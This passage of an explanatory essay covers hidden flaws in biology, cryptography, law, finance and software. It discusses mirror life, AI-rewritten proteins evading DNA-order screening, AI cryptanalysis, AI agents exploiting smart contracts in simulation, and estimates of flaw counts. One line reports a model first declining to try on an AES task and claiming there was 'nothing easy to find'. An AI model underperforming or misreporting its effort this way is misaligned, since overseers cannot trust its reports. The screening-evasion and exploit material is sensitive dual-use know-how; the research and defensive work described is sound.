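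Variety protects infrastructure less when different systems share suppliers. Two accelerators may have different magnets but both run EPICS control software, just as servers from competing makers shared the EDK II flaw. Attackers are already interested in common equipment. In August 2026, five US agencies warned that AI-generated scripts were probing one family of Siemens controllers across the country's critical infrastructure, according to Bureaucracy Times' *AI-Assisted Scripts Are Probing U.S. Industrial Control Systems* (2026).

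Variety among plants probably does more to prevent a precise attack than a crude one. An attacker has to understand a particular plant to damage its turbine without setting off the alarms. But a flaw in one widely used controller might be enough to shut down many plants at once, even if the attacker didn't know what each controller was connected to.

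## What undiscovered weaknesses might exist in biology?

In biology, a vulnerability is a gap in the defences of a body or an ecosystem, or in a safety system built to keep dangerous biology under control. Nobody designed bodies and ecosystems, so there is no manual to read and no company to report a flaw to. Very different living things also share the same basic chemistry, so a defence that depends on that chemistry could have the same gap in people, cattle and wheat.

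### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed, and in isolation it would work just as well as its ordinary counterpart. None exists, and none could evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

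In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that such bacteria could get past many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a reversed molecule fits immune receptors about as well as a left hand fits a right glove. To produce antibodies, for example, the body usually has to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

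Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, lungs and gut, and a healthy body clears them. It might not clear mirror bacteria, which could keep multiplying. Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many organisms that eat bacteria might not eat them. They could then spread like an invasive species and repeatedly expose people, animals and crops.

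Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". Experiments on individual mirror molecules support parts of it, but nobody can test the whole claim without building the organism. Mirror bacteria might also compete poorly, since some of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them.

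Louis Pasteur, who discovered molecular handedness in 1848, speculated about mirror life. A 2010 article in *Wired* suggested that mirror cells could be deadly, but according to Adamala and colleagues, nobody had analysed the risks thoroughly before they did. For most of the 176 years between Pasteur's discovery and their warning, there was no reason to, because nobody had any prospect of making mirror life. The delay needs explaining only for the last decade or two, when some laboratories had begun early work towards it.

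According to Think Global Health, some of the people who signed the warning had spent years working towards the technology, and most of the group was sceptical at first that it could be very dangerous. The group included synthetic biologists, immunologists, ecologists and plant disease specialists. The case looks a lot like Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge. The people who wanted to build mirror cells knew the chemistry, and others knew how much immunity depends on molecular shape, but few had reason to work through both. An AI that had read both literatures could plausibly have asked earlier whether mirror cells were dangerous, though experts would have had to decide whether the answer was worth worrying about.

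Mirror life is probably still a long way off. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., RAND, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. Signatories of the warning in *Science*, writing for Think Global Health, give the same range, but the two estimates are not independent because one of the RAND guide's five authors also signed the warning.

There is little open support for building a mirror organism. The synthetic biologist John Glass, another signatory, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea, and UNESCO recommended a global moratorium the same year. People disagree about how early in the research to stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that prevention is proving harder than one might expect, partly because individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines.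 The body breaks these molecules down slowly, which is useful in a drug but is also one reason to fear a whole bacterium made of them. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most research into such molecules, but would ban making a full set of the parts a mirror cell needs. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. In November 2026, RAND still described the policy discussions as "emerging".

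### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories usually order custom DNA from companies that make it. Many of these companies use software to check each order for dangerous sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical.

The software was built to recognise known dangers and their close relatives. AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but the protein is still predicted to do the same job. This is a bit like rewording a banned text to get it past a filter that looks for the original phrases. *The Paraphrase Project* investigated this problem.

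The team, led from Microsoft, began work in 2023. Heise online's *Study* reports that it used freely available AI tools to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening systems. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands went undetected. The researchers then worked with the screening providers on patches. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

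The 97% applies only to the variants most likely to keep working like the original proteins, not to all 75,000. It is also hard to say how dangerous the missed 3% are, because all the variants were computer predictions and the team did not make the proteins to see whether they worked. Some of the missed sequences may be harmless.

This was in effect a zero-day, and as far as anyone knows the defenders found it first. They kept it secret while they wrote the patches, then published in October 2025. But they withheld some of the data and methods, which they regarded as an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, holds the restricted material and decides which researchers can see it and how much they can see. *Science* accepted this arrangement as a condition of publishing the paper.

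The patches work best against new versions of known dangers. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks the larger challenge is predicting harmful proteins that nobody has made yet, and a protein that did harm in a new way might not resemble anything on any list. Laws and safety rules have a similar gap. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) argues that oversight based on particular sequences and organisms is poorly suited to engineered systems that don't fit the usual categories. Tucholski recommends that regulators pay more attention to what a system does and where people will use it.

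### Claude's search of public DNA data

Wittmann and colleagues set out to find a flaw, but AI can also search biological data without anyone knowing what it might find. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a discovery made that way. It gives some idea of how such a search would go, though the discovery itself is not a vulnerability.

Anthropic asked its Claude Mythos 5 model to search a public collection of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes how one agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it. After 949 sessions and 21.5 hours, the agents had filed 19 reports for people to read.

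One of the 19 came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA of a virus that infects bacteria when it noticed a repeating pattern next to an unusual enzyme. Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the repeats and checked whether any known system or published paper matched them. The pattern resembles CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as odd repeats in bacterial DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the find was made "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

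Other biologists soon disputed this. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published the finding, but they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished results with it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

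Nobody has published evidence that settles this. Anthropic's technical report supports both sides to some extent. The search ran without human intervention, but its authors then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told *The New York Times* that many people in the field knew about these systems. If Anthropic is right about the training data, this is a rediscovery like Meltdown's, in which the first finders hadn't told anyone. For anyone worried about hidden dangers, that would be almost as interesting as a first discovery, since it would mean that a day of computing can reproduce what specialists know and have kept to themselves.

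A second complaint is that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. *Media Monitor* (2026) quotes this widely shared objection in its summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The agents found the pattern in less than a day, but Anthropic is still following it up in the laboratory and doesn't yet know what this cluster does. Its scientists have shown that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules, though they have not shown that the enzyme is active.

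### Why biological flaws are harder to fix

Researchers can seldom test an idea in biology as quickly as they can run a program to see whether it crashes. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Anthropic gave its models 48 hours to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, but checking such designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. Other tests are too dangerous to run. An experiment to prove that mirror bacteria could kill people would require making the bacteria. Defenders may therefore have to act on arguments that nobody can confirm, and they will sometimes restrict harmless research. The same difficulty hinders attackers, who can't easily find out whether an idea would work.

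Flaws in biology are also harder to fix than flaws in software. A software company can write one patch and copy it to a billion machines at almost no cost. The closest equivalent for the human body is a vaccine, which someone has to develop, test, manufacture and give to each person separately. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisations. Wild animals and plants would be much harder to protect. Adamala and colleagues expect that antibiotics and resistant crops could save only a fraction of what mirror bacteria threatened, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems while the bacteria were spreading and evolving.

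Someone who finds a biological flaw may have nobody to report it to. Jann Horn could report Meltdown to Intel, and Wittmann's team could go to four screening providers, but no company maintains the immune system. Publishing a warning informs potential attackers as much as defenders, while keeping it secret may leave other scientists working towards the danger without realising it. "Confronting risks of mirror life" made its warning public, which was easier to justify because the technology was at least a decade away.

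Bodies are safer than computers in one respect. Every copy of a Windows program has the same flaws, but people's immune systems differ, and even terrible epidemics usually leave many survivors. This protection is weaker when the flaw is in something all bodies share. Handedness is about as widely shared as anything in biology, which is why Adamala and colleagues are worried about so many species at once.

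### Has evolution already found the worst?

Bacteria and viruses have been attacking other living things for billions of years, in numbers no laboratory could match. If immune systems had a serious gap, we might expect some microbe to have exploited it by now, and the surviving hosts to have evolved a defence.

This is a good argument for organisms close to those that exist today, because evolution has produced enormous numbers of small variations and most of them evidently don't lead to catastrophe. But evolution still produces new diseases as hosts and environments change.

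The argument that evolution would already have found a deadlier disease is much weaker for organisms unlike anything alive. Evolution works rather like a fuzzer, altering what it has and keeping the changes that help, but each intermediate form has to survive. A bacterium with one mirror-image protein gains nothing from it, so no path of small improvements leads from ordinary life to mirror life. Fuzzers similarly got no signal that they were getting closer to the FFmpeg bug triggered by the 65,536th slice. A scientist, however, can plan many changes that are useless until the last one is in place. Natural selection also favours microbes that spread, whether or not they kill, so the absence of a deadlier disease in nature is not strong evidence that one is impossible.

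People also don't know everything evolution has produced. The enzyme system that Claude and Mestre's team found may be very old, but no catalogue included it until recently. We should expect fewer dangerous surprises among organisms similar to existing life than the number of possible organisms might suggest, but evolution gives us very little information about organisms unlike these.

### Is laboratory skill the real limit?

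Another objection is that ideas in biology are easier to come up with than to make work. A design on a computer doesn't hurt anyone until someone turns it into a living thing, which takes equipment, materials and years of practice.

The US National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) largely supported this view. It concluded that AI tools could help design fairly simple things such as toxins, but that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, partly because the data needed to train such a tool did not exist. It also stressed that someone still has to physically produce any design, a bottleneck that AI does not remove.

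Part of this assessment soon needed revising. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete virus genomes, some of which worked when the researchers made them. These viruses infect only bacteria and are closely modeled on a natural virus, so they are far from a new human disease, but the result shows how quickly statements about what AI can't design may go out of date.

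The point about physical work has held up better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Around 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the others, a difference of about one person. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a small benefit is possible. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger.

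Anthropic leaves all the physical work in its laboratory to human scientists. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude may one day run the equipment, "but we aren't doing that today." Other companies have gone further with simple experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed over 36,000 reactions for a robotic laboratory and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. These reactions suited automation because robots could run thousands of them in parallel on a small scale and measure each result the same way. Working out what an unknown enzyme does inside a virus is harder to automate because it requires many different experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last.

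Laboratory skill is probably the main limit on using a biological weakness today, and mirror life is an extreme example. Adamala and colleagues say that making even a simple mirror bacterium would be far more complex than any biological engineering so far. But recognising a weakness depends much less on laboratory skill. The 38 scientists worked out the danger of mirror bacteria from published research without making one, and an AI could in principle do the same for some other danger.

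Someone can understand a biological danger before anyone is able to cause it. For mirror life, that gap may be 10 to 30 years, which is enough time to agree on a ban. The gap would be much shorter for a weakness that someone could exploit with ordinary equipment and mail-order DNA, and better laboratory automation would shorten it further. Defenders also need laboratory skill, usually more than attackers do, because an attack has to work only once, while a vaccine has to be safe and reach millions of people.

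## Do cryptography, law and finance contain undiscovered flaws too?

The need for laboratory work limits what anyone can do with a biological weakness, but cryptography, law and finance run on written rules, so someone who finds a flaw in them may need only a computer or a good lawyer to use it. In 2026 AI models found new flaws in cryptography, including some in systems people use every day. AI has also found flaws in programs that handle money, but there is much less evidence about law.

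### Problems that people believe are hard

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. One widely used method, RSA, works because a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that no such way exists, and the same is true of the other mathematical problems that protect internet traffic. People trust them because experts have attacked them for years without success, but we would see the same thing if a fast method existed and nobody had thought of it.

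A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could break RSA and its main alternative, elliptic curve cryptography. The US standards agency NIST has therefore held competitions to choose "post-quantum" replacements. One candidate, SIKE, reached the fourth round before two mathematicians broke it in the summer of 2022.

SIKE let two people agree on a secret key while others listened. Each person took a secret walk through a network of elliptic curves, then published the curve where the walk ended, along with extra information the other person needed. An eavesdropper who could reconstruct either walk would have the key. David Jao, who helped invent the method in 2011, compared reconstructing a walk to factoring in RSA, according to The Hacker News (2022).

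Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru solved it with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The theorem concerns gluing two curves together and following a path from the combined object. The path normally leads to an object that doesn't split, but in special cases the result splits into two curves again. Castryck and Decru used this to test guesses about part of the secret walk, since the result split if a guess was correct and not otherwise. SIKE's smallest version had roughly 10⁶⁵ possible walks, but an attacker who can check a walk piece by piece needs only a few hundred guesses.

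*SIKE Broken* (2022) quotes the original announcement that the attack on SIKE took about an hour on a single processor core. A later version of Castryck and Decru's paper, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, reduces the time to about ten minutes.

Kani's theorem was already 14 years old when Jao and a colleague proposed the method, so this was another case of undiscovered public knowledge. Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that Decru had been trying to build on the method rather than break it. He and Castryck came across the theorem while reading, and Castryck said the attack then took a day or two to work out. NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard, so its failure did little damage.

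### What AI found in 2026

Another NIST candidate, HAWK, was found to be much weaker than believed in July 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message, and it had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One of its agents had dismissed the idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it.

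The attack cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody was relying on HAWK, and Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that its designers have since withdrawn it from the competition.

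Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that encrypts most of the world's data. The common version of AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The new attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It is still impractical because the attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted with the same key.

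At first the model didn't make a serious attempt. It reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find", and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for new ideas. The model took about a week to find the result, and two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right.

A cryptographic design can also fail even if the mathematical problem it relies on is as hard as everyone thinks. Naskręcki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published designs, and in every case the mistake was in how the designers had used the hard problem. One was a "commitment", which is supposed to work like a sealed envelope whose contents the sender can't change, but the sender could open this one to reveal any message. Flaws like these may be common in designs that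 few people have examined, and designers can repair them without giving up the underlying mathematics.

### Attacks on cryptography in use

In November Anthropic published an attack on the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's widely used post-quantum standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic.

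The attack does not break either standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, vastly more than older attacks need. It has an advantage only when the lattice's components get bigger. If n is the size of each component and their number stays fixed, the running time grows as n to a power proportional to log n, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice. Anthropic's other lattice papers strengthened the case for this type of cryptography, so an AI search can also provide better reasons to trust a system.

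In a more serious announcement in December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly said that while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in cryptography that internet users rely on today. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, not in how programmers applied it, so they are as old as the methods and were latent vulnerabilities in the strictest sense. The companies say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

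They did not name the affected methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that narrows this to a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known since at least October and that an attacker would not need a quantum computer.

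AI has therefore found mathematical flaws in deployed cryptography, which is a much bigger step than the attack on HAWK. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the flaws are, because "a weaker version" could be one that protects many old devices or one that hardly anyone uses.

### Two assumptions that turned out to be false

Computer scientists also rely on beliefs about which problems are hard outside cryptography. One such problem is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements. Another is finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and argued from this that many other problems were hard too.

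Both assumptions are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

This makes no difference to anyone's software. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would save less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method had no extra overhead, and it almost certainly has a lot. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the new exponent to halve the steps.

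The result weakens the argument that a problem must be hard because many clever people have failed to solve it. Researchers had shown that if either assumption was true, a third problem, about triangles in networks, had to be hard too. Many considered this triangle problem one of the most reliably hard in the field. A faster method for a version of it therefore refuted both assumptions. The method adapted a 1982 algorithm that used an identity published the year before. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with a different identity and failed.

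Later that month OpenAI's model refuted a more famous assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that no method can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than trying every combination. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm still tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. But CIRG mentions that researchers have already used the refutation to devise new attacks on structured lattices, so even a result with no practical use can concern cryptographers.

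### Legal zero-days

Laws also have consequences that nobody noticed when the laws were passed. Since 1901 Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament. In July 2017 a senator resigned after learning that he was still a citizen of New Zealand, which he had left as a small child. Other politicians then checked their status, and some found that a foreign country considered them citizens because of where they or their parents were born. The Deputy Prime Minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the crisis lasted about 18 months.

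In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) use this case to define a new type of risk. A legal zero-day must be a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact. It must take effect at once, without a court case or an official's decision. It must come from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new law doesn't count. It must also cause serious disruption and take weeks or months to fix. They worry that an AI system, or someone using one, could collect such flaws and use them to paralyse a regulator at a critical moment.

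The Australian case doesn't fully fit this definition, because the country's High Court had to decide who was disqualified. Flaws that need no ruling may be quite rare. But Sadler and Sherburn also cite New Zealand's discovery in 2013 that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated many appointments. People found these flaws more or less by accident, so a systematic search might well find more.

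Sadler and Sherburn tested whether AI could find such flaws by asking lawyers to plant them in real legislation. In one puzzle, a lawyer slightly changed some definitions so that they still sounded natural but allowed conduct the law was meant to forbid. The models received both versions of the law and had to explain what had gone wrong and why it mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 10%, followed by o3 with about 7%. The other four models scored between 2% and 5%.

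These scores are so low that even the best model's margin of error includes zero. But the models date from mid-2025, so we can infer little from the results about what current ones can do. The test was easier than a real search in one way, because the models could compare two versions of a shortened text. It was also harder in another way, because each puzzle had one accepted answer and models got no credit for finding other real flaws.

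### Searching for tax loopholes

Schneier compares the tax code to software when he argues that an AI could hack it. A tax code is a set of instructions that takes financial facts as input and produces a bill. Its loopholes are vulnerabilities, tax avoidance schemes are exploits, and the lawyers and accountants who devise them are the hackers. His examples include the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinational companies used to shift profits to places with low taxes. It worked because of how several countries' laws interacted, much as two interacting mistakes caused the OpenBSD crash.

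Researchers have already automated a simple version of this search. In 2016 Erik Hemberg and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a program that generated sequences of transactions between partnerships, kept those that reduced tax without attracting an audit, and varied them further. The audit rules evolved at the same time to catch the successful schemes, and new schemes appeared as the old ones became detectable.

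That experiment used a simplified model of tax law and a type of scheme that the authorities already knew about. It supports Schneier's claim that a computer can search for loopholes once someone has translated the rules into code, but we can't infer from it how many loopholes a real tax code contains. Language models may remove the need for this translation, since they can read the law as written, though checking the loopholes they propose would still be hard.

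### Smart contracts

Some financial rules are already written as code. A smart contract is a program that automatically holds and transfers money on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. If the program has a flaw, an attacker can often take the money directly.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of how well AI agents could exploit smart contracts. The researchers collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and gave ten models a simulated copy of the blockchain as it was before each attack. Together, the models exploited 207 of the contracts, which would have yielded about $550 million. To rule out the possibility that the models were recalling known attacks, the researchers separately counted contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended. The models' exploits of these contracts would have yielded $4.6 million.

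The researchers then ran two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new vulnerabilities, together worth $3,694. In one, the developers had forgotten to make a function read-only, so anyone could call it repeatedly to increase their own balance. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, so a thief would have made a profit of $218.

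That is a tiny profit, and two flaws in 2,849 contracts doesn't suggest that there were many easily found ones. But if running the model had cost half as much, the profit would have been almost $2,000, and the models are now a year out of date. Four days after the discovery, someone else independently exploited one of the two flaws and took about $1,000.

### How quickly people can confirm, use and repair a flaw

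| | Confirming the flaw | Using it | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Hours if the attack runs, weeks or more if it exists only on paper | Quick for a practical attack, impossible for many others | Years, and some devices need new hardware |
| Law | Often months or years, if a court has to decide | Sometimes immediate, but courts may reverse the result | Weeks to years |
| Smart contracts | Minutes, on a simulated blockchain | Minutes | Often impossible, so owners must move the money |

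Smart contracts are the most exposed to a sudden improvement in AI, because an agent can test for itself whether an exploit works and take the money immediately. Law is the least exposed, because people can still dispute whether a loophole is valid after someone finds it.

Cryptography is unusual because a repair can't undo all the damage. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Better encryption will protect new messages but not those already collected. Owners of devices with built-in cryptography may also have to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum methods, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Many organisations with less money and expertise will presumably take longer.

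### Can a judge refuse an absurd result?

A judge can reject a lawyer's clever reading of a law, whereas a computer carries out a flawed instruction as written. In 1928 an American taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory, set up a company, used it to transfer shares to herself, and dissolved it within a week. Each step matched the tax law's definition of a corporate reorganisation, which would have lowered her tax. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that the transaction was not a reorganisation because it had no business purpose. Many countries now have general rules that let tax authorities disregard schemes like this.

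This safeguard is a good reason to expect fewer disasters from legal flaws than from software flaws, but it doesn't always work. In the Australian case, the government argued that politicians who hadn't known about their second citizenship should keep their seats. The High Court preferred a stricter reading and disqualified five of the seven whose cases it heard, partly because testing what each person had known would have created uncertainty. Judges value predictable rules, so they will sometimes accept an odd result. Legal corrections are also slow. Gregory's case took more than six years, and Ireland let companies that already used the Double Irish continue until the end of 2020, nearly six years after closing it to new companies.

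People can overrule computers too, if they have the authority and act before the money is gone. After US share prices briefly collapsed in May 2010, stock exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The fund's rules delayed withdrawals for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to agree to change the blockchain's records and return the money.

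Judges and regulators also have to deal with schemes one at a time. If AI made it easy to invent a slightly different tax scheme for each of a hundred thousand clients, the authorities would have to detect and challenge each one before a judge could call the result absurd.

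## How many software flaws remain undiscovered?

Dealing with flaws one at a time, whether in software or tax law, works only if there are few enough of them. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in any large program. Researchers' estimates mostly cover only the flaws that a particular kind of search would still find, so the true number may be much higher.

In 2014 people were debating whether the US government should report the flaws its hackers discovered or keep them secret and use them. *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (Schneier, 2014) argued that the answer depends on how common flaws are. If they are sparse, every fix removes a noticeable share and may deprive a rival of a flaw it had also found. If they are plentiful, two countries will mostly find different flaws, and a criminal who loses one can easily find another.

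In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a talk given in August 2014, the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of six thousand makes no measurable difference. Geer proposed that the US government buy every flaw on the market, by offering ten times any competing bid, and then publish them all (excerpted on the Dailydave mailing list). This would waste money if flaws were dense.

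Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. So fixing a flaw can matter even if a huge number remain, as long as somebody else was about to find it.

### Counting frogs

In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested borrowing capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many frogs are in a pond. They catch some frogs, mark them and put them back, then later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the frogs.

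The same reasoning works for two people who search a program separately. Suppose A reports 40 flaws, B reports 50, and 5 flaws are on both lists. B found 5 of A's 40, or one in eight. If B also found one in eight of all the flaws, the program has 50 × 8 = 400. In general, the estimate is the product of the two totals divided by the overlap. Together A and B have found 85 different flaws, so about 315 remain.

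If the lists had 25 flaws in common, the estimate would be 40 × 50 / 25 = 80. A and B would have found 65 of those, leaving only 15 undiscovered.

Geer also described a method that needs only one searcher. Biologists catch frogs for a fixed time and remove them, then repeat the hunt with the same effort. If the first hunt catches 78 frogs and the second 57, the catch has fallen by 27%. The first hunt therefore presumably removed about 27% of the frogs, which means the pond started with about 290. Patching a software flaw is like removing a frog, so a program whose developers have issued patches at a steady rate for years may still contain many undiscovered flaws.

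### Why the overlap can mislead

Capture-recapture assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are easy for everyone, both searchers will find those, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low.

Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones, and two searchers each find 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. They will probably have about 32 easy flaws in common and no hard ones. Estimating the total from this overlap gives 50 × 50 / 32, or about 78 flaws, when the program has 1,050.

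AI models find some flaws far more easily than others. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten of the cheaper models on 95 published vulnerabilities that AI had originally discovered. Each model had four tries with extra context about the code. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others. Most of the easy flaws were in JavaScript or PHP programs, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C, the main language of the Linux kernel.

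Using two similar AI models makes the problem worse, because they tend to find and miss the same flaws. The extreme case is running one model twice. Suppose the model can find only 60 of a program's flaws, and has an 80% chance of catching each of those in any one run. Each run will find about 48 flaws, with about 38 in common, so the formula will give an estimate of about 60 even if the program has 6,000.

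*HoF-Bench* found more of the flaws by dividing a fixed number of tries among several models than by giving them all to one, because the models' blind spots only partly overlapped. But models that learned from similar code could share many blind spots, and a flaw that none of them can find has no effect on the overlap between their findings.

The estimate can also be too high. Two searchers who look at different parts of a program will find few of the same flaws, even if the total number of flaws is small. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, points out that attackers deliberately concentrate on code that they know defenders don't fuzz.

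One remedy, which Geer takes from a 1993 study of software design at Bell Labs, is to sort flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimate the number in each group separately. This works only if different searchers find some of the same flaws in every group. In the hardest group they may find none of the same flaws, and then the formula divides by zero and can't give an upper limit.

The removal method can go wrong when an AI model does the searching, because the model may stop too early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave several models files that contained different numbers of flaws. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 39% in files with nine. A model like this leaves flaws for its second search that it could have found in its first. The number found then falls too slowly from one search to the next, which makes the estimated total too high. Newer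 models may keep searching for longer, but a single search by any model is probably a poor guide to how many flaws there are.

### Did OpenBSD run out of flaws?

The best early evidence that people can run out of flaws to find in a program comes from OpenBSD. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) traced the 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005 to the versions that introduced them. It found that 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. The paper counted only those 87 when looking for a decline, because newly written flaws could have hidden a decline among the old ones.

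People reported 58 of the original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. (These add up to 86, one short of the total.) Ozment and Schechter then tried seven statistical models that engineers use to predict failures. Only one fitted the data well enough, and it estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. That implies about 129 flaws at the start and about 42 still undiscovered.

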